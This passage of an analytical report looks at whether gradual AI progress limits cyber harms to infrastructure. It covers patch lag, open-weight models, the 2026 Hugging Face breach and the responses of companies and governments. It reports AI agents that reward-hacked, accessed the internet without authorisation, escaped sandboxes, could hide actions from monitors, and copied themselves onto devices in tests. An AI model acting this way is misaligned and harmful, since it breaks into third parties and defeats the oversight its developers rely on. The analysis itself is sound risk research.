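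Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents and misuse, and they don't think AI companies can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for advertising or fraud, because only the person combining the steps of the attack knows. So they think the main defences must be at the target of the attack, such as email filters, secure operating systems and trained staff. They rely on the same defences, including better-protected infrastructure, to protect against an AI system that goes against its makers' wishes.

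Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have powerful AI, so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools that test open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs. If companies trained every model to refuse this kind of work, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers could train their own models. For the attacks that still succeed, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They oppose restricting AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model would then expose everyone who depended on it.

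The two halves of this argument are in tension, because hospitals and utilities that adopt AI slowly will also be slow to use it for defence, whereas a criminal needs nobody's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged the attacker's advantage in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They wrote that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, while their forecast about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. They also accepted that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and concluded that governments should spend those months on resilience. They blamed a sclerotic federal government for the lack of investment in resilience so far. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan still expected AI's effects, "both good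 and bad", to take decades.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) that it is plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence. They admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They remain cautiously optimistic that methods of controlling agents can keep up if companies invest in them.

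The essay also argues that most cybercriminals use simple methods, and that their main difficulty is turning a break-in into money. That may explain why cheap AI has led to more theft but not to blackouts. The argument is less reassuring about a government or group whose goal is the blackout itself, since it doesn't need to make money from the attack.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, starts from the opposite assumption, that AI may become enormously capable within a few years. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, superintelligent AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone.

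Buterin objects that the leading AI in this story gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), enough to stop even measles from spreading. He doesn't claim that such an attack would leave people unharmed, but an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk one that would probably fail in part.

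His argument about computers is similar. In the short term, if only attackers had a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws, they would find a great many. Once everyone has the tool, developers can use it before they release a program. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the tool finds 990 of them. If the developer fixes those before release, an attacker with the same tool will find almost nothing, because it misses the same ten. Buterin expects some flaws to survive in unimportant software and where people's intentions are hard to specify, but not in the few systems that keep people alive.

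An attacker with a better tool might find the flaws the developer missed, so the developer has to search again whenever the tools improve. This defence also works only for programs that somebody still maintains, so it doesn't protect a pump controller whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago.

Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". This supports the argument from section 2 that a takeover is harder under gradual progress. But to cause a blackout, an attacker only has to be ahead of the company it attacks, even if the rest of the world is well defended. Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and he still thinks it would be safer if superintelligence took thirty years to arrive instead of three.

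### How long the head start lasts

When progress is gradual, a new ability usually appears first at one or two AI companies, which can decide who gets it. Months later, cheaper models can do the same things. Some of these are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run them and nobody can withdraw them. In the months before cheaper models catch up, defenders can use the new ability while most attackers can't.

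Several estimates of this head start are fairly close. One study tested models on seven existing hacking benchmarks and 291 new tasks (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Ten professional hackers helped estimate how long each new task would take a person. In that study, the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. For AI ability in general, the lag is about four months.

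Tests against known benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train for them. But other evidence suggests that defenders' head start can be even shorter. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no earlier model had solved, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Within weeks, the security company XBOW reported that GPT-5.5 could hack about as well, and Resilient Cyber noted that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use it. Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor.

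Other models could also do some of what Mythos did. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* describes an experiment in which the security researcher Stanislav Fort tried eight cheap open-weight models on a decades-old flaw that Anthropic had given as an example of what Mythos could find. All eight found it, but they had an advantage because Fort already knew the flaw was there, while Mythos had to look for it.

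In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these AI abilities from malicious users.

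### Head start against repair time

Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders find a flaw, write a fix and install it. If finding the flaw and writing the fix take 90 days, the deadline that Google's flaw-hunting team usually gives a supplier, then a lag of 5.7 months (173 days) leaves operators about 83 days to install it.

As a rough figure for office computers, Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Control systems are harder to update, because an operator may have to stop the equipment first. If a plant installs all its repairs during one maintenance stop a year, and repairs become available at random times, the chance that the next stop comes within 83 days is 83 ÷ 365, or 23%.

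| Lag of open-weight models | Days left to install the repair | Office computers: half of flaws repaired in time? | Plants that stop once a year: share repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 | No | 9% |
| 5.7 months | 83 | Yes | 23% |
| 7 months | 123 | Yes | 34% |

In the middle row, 77% of the plants still have the flaw when attackers get a model that can find it, and those plants keep it for another 141 days on average. The yearly stop is an assumption, and some operators install repairs much sooner. The rules for the more important parts of the American high-voltage grid give companies 35 days to assess a repair and another 35 to install it. That total of 70 days fits into 83 days but not into 32. However, the rules also let a company write a plan for reducing the risk instead of installing the repair.

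The plants are exposed without any jump in AI ability because their repairs take too long, as in the simple model in section 1. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, attackers' models can handle tasks more than twice as long by the end of those 141 days.

A sudden jump could shorten or lengthen defenders' head start. If the company that made the jump kept its model secure, its rivals might need longer than usual to copy it, and defenders would gain time. If thieves took the model on the first day, defenders would have no head start.

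Something like this theft happened in 2017, without AI. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* recounts how, in April of that year, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools made by the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency. Attackers built the tools into two worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves), WannaCry and NotPetya. Microsoft had already issued a free repair for the flaw on 14 March, but WannaCry struck 59 days later and disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya struck 105 days after the repair. The American government put NotPetya's cost at about 10 billion dollars, which is large but well short of a catastrophe by this report's definition.

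GovAI concludes that the hard part of building such a worm is developing the tools to exploit a flaw, so AI that did this well would let many more people try. The best evidence in defenders' favor comes from the same history. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security has since made that much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. So defenders can close off a whole type of attack, but doing so took them years.

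### What early access has achieved

AI companies have tried to use the head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic wrote that attackers might benefit first if laboratories released such models carelessly, but that it expected defenders to gain the advantage in the long run by fixing flaws "before new code ever ships". OpenAI responded with Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers vetted defenders a model that refuses fewer requests, and later with the Daybreak programme.

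AI found many software flaws in 2026. Resilient Cyber reported that Microsoft used a system of several models to find 16 in the part of Windows that handles network traffic, four of them critical. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports that AI found 75 in one month in the products of Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Mozilla counted 271 fixes to its browser, though critics could trace them to as few as three entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. One entry can cover many bugs, so Mozilla's number may be right, but it is hard to compare with others. By late April, VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, could tie only one catalogue entry directly to Project Glasswing.

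Finding flaws is easier than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Some delay was inevitable, because many had been found very recently and responsible researchers keep quiet about a flaw until its repair is ready. But an interviewee told Fortune (2026) that his side already had more flaws than it could deal with: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." For an organisation like that, a better search tool makes the pile bigger, and attackers with a similar tool have more flaws to choose from.

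Attackers have also used AI to find new flaws. In May 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first documented case. They said with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to discover and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to get round two-factor authentication (the extra code that many services require at login). Defenders had announced dozens of flaws by then, but attackers hide the ones they find, so there may be more cases than this one.

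Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta, also thinks AI has so far favoured defenders, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*. He warns that states will train open-weight models further and turn them into weapons, which no early-access programme can prevent. Theoretical work also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end. A survey of earlier writing, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), collected nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders.

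### Catching an intruder

Defenders don't have to remove every flaw if they can catch an intruder in time. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers because it is good at detection and poor at deception. This advantage matters most for attacks on physical equipment, where intruders have needed to stay hidden for a long time, as they did in Ukraine. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, written after the Hugging Face breach, still predicts that defenders will have the advantage in the long term, but that attackers will have openings in the meantime.

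The breach supports both halves of that forecast. Hugging Face used AI to spot the intruders, isolate its systems and replace its keys, but CyberScoop points out that this came too late to protect its private data. A defender who has to wait for a manager's approval is slow compared with agents that act within seconds. Hugging Face, quoted by Willison, says attackers working at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents can test more ways in and replace the ones that fail.

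Other attacks in 2026 were faster still. In May a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud tampered with 42 packages of widely used software in six minutes. No human team can respond in that time, so the defence has to be automatic. But in a survey described in United States Cybersecurity Magazine, only 8% of respondents said they were prepared to use AI security systems effectively.

Signs of an intruder help defenders only if somebody is watching for them. A large bank has staff monitoring its network day and night, but a town's water company may have one person who looks after both the computers and the pumps.

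### Why utilities stay exposed

In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was reachable from the internet, and American agencies believed the attackers had used the manufacturer's default password, 1111. Staff switched to manual operation and nobody lost water. The attackers needed no AI and no newly discovered flaw, and the authority could have changed the password at any time after installing the device, so a head start for defenders would not have made a difference.

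The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. These small systems have few customers to share the cost of a security specialist or a new controller, and control equipment often stays in use for decades. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal security requirements, and that some still used default passwords. The agency had told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water industry groups sued.

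Early access doesn't reach these operators directly. A small utility benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, if it installs the update, but nobody at Microsoft is looking for flaws in the utility's pump controllers. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, approves of OpenAI's Daybreak but asks who counts as "us" when a company promises to defend us. It also raises the concern that the gap between attackers and defenders will widen faster than anyone can distribute the defences. After Mythos appeared, the American treasury secretary and the chairman of the central bank called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss it, but there are too many water companies to gather in the same way.

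Old and unusual equipment gives some protection. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* notes that Mythos was strongest on common software, which it had seen most of in training, and weakest on legacy and industrial systems. It warns that the model may still succeed on those systems when its user has the missing expertise. Defenders also can't yet rely on such a model to find flaws in a twenty-year-old controller. But the engineers who run the controller have the expertise the model lacks, so they might get more from it than an outsider could, if they had access and time.

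Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, doubt that operators will repair all such systems in time. They foresee perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" before continuous repair becomes normal. Anthropic and the Irregular Warfare Initiative expect the same pattern, with defenders eventually gaining the advantage. The difficulty for infrastructure is the transition. Browser users may get through it within months because a browser can update itself overnight, but a pumping station could be among the last places to do so.

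Operators who can't repair flaws quickly have other options. A reader of Schneier and Raghavan's essay remarked that the safest machines are very old ones that can't communicate, and that designers should disconnect industrial systems from public networks. Disconnection protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, however fast AI improves or long open-weight models lag. Changing a default password takes minutes, and staff who can work the pumps by hand, as at Aliquippa, limit the damage when everything else fails. None of these measures is free. For example, a utility that gives up remote access can no longer have one operator look after several stations from one place, and has to pay someone to drive between them.

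## Whether gradual progress gives warnings, and whether they are heeded

People who run a water company are more likely to pay for better security after a neighbouring company has lost control of its pumps. If AI improves gradually, weak systems should cause small accidents before strong ones can cause large ones, and people can learn from the small ones. The second premise of the argument in section 1 includes the claim that such warnings arrive before an AI system can do the harm, but they help only if people act on them.

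### What counts as a try

In her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier objects to the claim that humanity gets only one chance to build a safe superintelligence. She writes that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we’ll have more than one shot at the goal". In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms finds this confusing. On his most charitable reading, people would work with AI systems about as intelligent as themselves before they met a far superior one. They would fail to align some of the weaker systems, survive, and do better later. Harms compares this to practising on weak enemies in a role-playing game before facing the final one. He sees some truth in it, as long as the practice doesn't make people complacent.

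But Harms denies that this amounts to more than one shot. The "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that could succeed. Harms compares this to astronomers noticing an asteroid very late. Engineers can use everything they know about spacecraft, but they have time for only one attempt to deflect it.

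Collier and Harms mean different things by a "try". Collier counts any attempt to align an AI system, as long as people can learn from the attempt if it fails. Harms counts only attempts with a system so strong that failure would be permanent. Gradual progress gives many tries in Collier's sense, but in Harms's sense nobody gets a second try after a failure, however fast or slow progress is. Both can be right, so they need to ask how much each failure of a weak system reduces the chance of failing with the first system able to take over.

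Suppose that chance starts at 90%. If each failure of a weaker system removes a fifth of the remaining risk, ten failures reduce it to about 10%. If each removes only a fiftieth, ten failures leave it at about 74%, and reaching 10% takes roughly 109 failures. Slower progress gives people more failures to learn from, but how much they learn from each one depends on how closely the weaker systems resemble the strong one.

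Harms gives a reason why gradual progress might not give warnings. An AI that can't take over gains little by plotting to, so the first system that plots seriously may also be the first that could succeed. He calls this a hard call and says his argument doesn't depend on it. He also thinks Collier misstates Yudkowsky's view, which is that today's alignment research is insufficient, not irrelevant. Whether it stays insufficient may depend on how much of the research can be done by AI systems of roughly human ability.

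The July breach is a small example of how well such lessons carry over. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames it partly on reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well. Researchers had known about this problem for a decade. In one famous case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also pursuing a score by unintended means, which supports Collier's view that people can learn something about strong systems from weak ones. But ten years of research on the problem did not prevent the attack, a failure Harms might have expected.

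The dispute mostly disappears for harms that society can recover from. A country that loses electricity for a week gets another try by either definition, because it still exists and people still control it. Ukraine's grid operators faced a second attack a year after the first. However, an attack on many utilities at once gives none of them a chance to learn from the others, and having many tries helps little if each failure kills thousands of people.

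### Small steps and strong reactions

Slow progress could also make people less careful. Each new model that causes no disaster is evidence that the next one will be safe. By a standard rule of thumb, the chance of a first failure after n successes is 1/(n + 2), which is about 8% after ten harmless releases and 2% after fifty. The rule assumes that all the releases are alike, but each new model is more capable than those before it, so a good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A company that would never accept a 64% chance of disaster in one step might still reach that total risk by taking fifty steps with a 2% chance each.

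A sudden danger can make people more careful because it has an obvious starting point, while gradual progress may have no single moment at which anyone has to ask whether it is safe to go on. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed whether their new collider could endanger the planet. Both groups found that it was safe to go ahead, so we don't know whether they would have stopped if the answer had been less clear.

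On the other hand, people often react strongly to harm they can see. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors, although the accident happened in another country and in a different kind of reactor. A similar accident with AI might lead to a stricter response than the evidence justified. The reaction would probably be weaker if the harm had no clear cause, as with the outages of November 2026, or if much of the economy already depended on the technology.

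In 2025, Harms thought AI developers were already noticing a steady trickle of warning signs, but none alarming enough to make most of them change course. He also quotes a passage from the book in which the cautious side wins an argument about whether to build a smarter AI, but then foreign spies steal a copy and more reckless people run it. So a warning may have to persuade everybody who could build or steal the system.

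### How the companies responded

OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The company had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the message board.

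OpenAI responded quickly once it had connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let work resume one project at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In *pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all its research, training or products.

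The new monitoring rules may matter more than the pause. OpenAI used to concentrate on the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitors every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses a mistake from June, when on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm. Responding within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one machine to several clusters, but too slow for the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which needed only six minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

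Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations. On 31 August the company wrote that it had halted external hacking evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to just the first proposal, the only one it could carry out alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

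On 3 September, 44 days after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its critical level for hacking ability. It restricted the strongest hacking abilities to selected testers. On 20 September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

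This second pause lasted 11 days, according to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its closed environments. They found several ways out, including previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

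Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face incident was therefore one of many warnings, and most of the others reached the public late or without details.

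OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% in 25 days, so even a complete halt would have made only a small difference. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI admitted its September pause had hurt it competitively. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rivals would need to agree to such limits, and OpenAI has an interest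 in rules that slow its rivals as much as itself.

### How governments responded

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to 20 million dollars a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in a test, and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the bill would still apply because the attack took place outside the test and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale. Even so, the bill is poorly suited to the incident that prompted it, and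 at the end of November it was still in committee.

State officials began with investigations. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies.

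On 16 November California sued OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had told the public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state relies on consumer protection law and the old doctrine of public nuisance, and seeks financial penalties and changes to the company's practices. Hanson expected ordinary lawsuits to help keep AI under control (section 2), and this one shows that a state can bring such a case without a new law. It can't yet show whether the threat of being sued makes companies more careful, because the court has not ruled.

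The federal government preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump calls it morally binding but rejects any attempt to hold AI back, according to iDNES.cz (2026), *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and began work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 16 October 2026).

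The accord had no deadlines until December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. No law requires the companies to meet these dates.

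Voters seem to have noticed the warnings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from that month's congressional elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both houses, but AI was one issue among many, so the result doesn't show that people voted for a slowdown. More than two dozen members of the House have since formed a group that plans to assess AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

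By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast models improve and how much AI research runs without people. The minister in charge would gain the power to order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects new rules to be hard to pass, partly because Trump opposes them.

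A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, according to Tam in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not prevent the attack.

### Response times and new models

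If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the delays in 2026 look like this:

| Interval | Days | Growth in the length of task AI can complete |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access (late May) to alarm about the agents (19 July) | about 54 | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's disclosure (21 July) to first release of GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 1.3 times |
| Disclosure to voluntary accord | 70 | 1.5 times |
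| Disclosure to California's lawsuit | 118 | 2 times |
| Disclosure to deadline for minimum controls under the accord | 194 | 3 times |
| Passage of the SAFE AI Act to start of most measures | about 548 | 23 times |

The last row is the least certain, because the Act may never pass and the trend may not last 18 months. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, and METR can no longer reliably measure the longest tasks. Still, OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, while binding federal rules would apply to models several generations later. Unlike a company's pause, though, laws don't lapse when the company decides it has done enough.

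Gradual progress did provide a warning before any catastrophe, and the people closest to it acted on it. But the warning was an attack on a company that could repair the damage within days, so their response is weak evidence of how people would react to a subtler warning, or to a harm that continued while they argued about its cause. Oversight may also become harder as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it was getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

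Almost all of these measures apply to a few large AI companies. They don't replace old pump controllers, and they do little about open-weight models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its July agents soon. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will match those agents between November 2026 and February 2027, around when the accord's first deadlines fall due. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if somebody offering it to others had earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its model away may earn far less, and nobody can switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

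## Which harms might still need a sudden jump

The slow repairs and late rules of 2026 leave openings for attackers who improve only gradually, but some harms require more than an opening. In 2015 a skilled team cut the power to part of Ukraine for a few hours. The loss of human control of the world, which has never happened, is at the other extreme. Other harms fall between these two and require an attack to succeed in many places at once, to last for weeks, or to kill people who are nowhere near a computer.

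### Short and long blackouts

A regional outage needs no jump in ability, because people have caused one without AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, but CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* reports his view that they could in theory cut off a region by hacking a power station, or by obtaining an authorised user's login and ordering a shutdown. By late 2026, AI had done this only in simulation.

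To black out several regions for weeks, an attacker has to damage equipment at many sites before operators at any of them raise the alarm. Suppose the plan needs 200 sites, and each site's staff have a 2% chance per month of discovering an intruder. If preparation takes three months, the chance that nobody discovers anything is 0.98^600, or about 1 in 180,000. If AI agents prepare all 200 sites in one day, it is about 87%. Hurried agents would probably be easier to notice, but even if staff were thirty times as likely to discover them, the chance would be about 2%, thousands of times higher than with three months of preparation. An attacker can therefore gain a great deal from speed and numbers without becoming any cleverer, and gradual progress improves both.

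Speed doesn't solve the problem of causing lasting damage. The attackers near Kyiv failed to cause it at one station, and attackers here would face the same problem at all 200. A jump in intelligence might not solve it either, since agents would still have no real transformers to practise on.

Puerto Rico gives an idea of the harm. Hurricane Maria destroyed its grid in 2017, and some customers waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first six months, or roughly 0.09% of the population. The same rate among 100 million people would mean about 90,000 deaths. This is a rough comparison. It could be too high because the storm also wrecked roads and homes, or too low because Puerto Rico could get help from a mainland that still had electricity.

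### Amodei's botnet forecast

In the September essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei also worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that somebody else controls. He thought this one could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

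Amodei based his forecast on the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable swarm with the same misaligned behaviour could have done catastrophic damage, and that AI capability was growing at an accelerating rate. The forecast does not assume a sudden jump. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 2.8-fold in six months and 8-fold in twelve. But Amodei did not explain how a swarm that broke into one company would go on to control billions of devices. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that he gave few specifics and relied on an attack that began in a test without safeguards.

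Many security experts rejected the forecast. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet is a network of networks, with millions of routers from different makers and no central switch. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that the cost of computing power clearly limits an AI swarm, whereas an ordinary botnet runs almost for free.

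Many of the services that run over the routers depend on a few companies, so the diversity of the routers protects them less than it might seem. Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites the faulty update from one security firm that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers, and that persistent swarms could already do "many billions" in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) makes a similar point about banking and aviation. So an attacker could do much of the harm Amodei described without taking over the internet.

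The control Lee describes also has gaps. Thieves already steal the accounts that companies use to pay for AI models. In the Hürriyet article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technology risks, suggested that an AI system might rent computers from a cloud provider, beyond its maker's control, and pay for them itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the scenario "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need huge data centres just to run.

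### Copying itself onto cheap devices

A month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published experiments that partly answer Thickstun's objection. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to new machines, but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it on a simplified test network from which Anthropic had removed some security measures. Agents could also combine cheap devices to run a model that no single device could run. If each parameter takes half a byte, a 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 gigabytes of memory, so fifteen devices with a spare gigabyte each could hold one copy. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 such devices, and home internet connections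 would make it very slow. Thickstun's objection therefore still applies to the smartest models.

AI has progressed gradually towards self-replication. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 related tasks. They found that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but succeeded on many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

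Anthropic said that an AI worm on such weak hardware could take days over parts of the process, which could give defenders time to stop it. If each infected device infects one more every four days and nobody cleans any, 1,000 infected devices become a million in 40 days. If owners or internet providers clean each device after an average of three days, it infects fewer than one other on average and the botnet dies out. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Anthropic recommends that providers notify customers of an infection and limit them to a short list of safe websites, which worked well against the earlier Mirai botnet.

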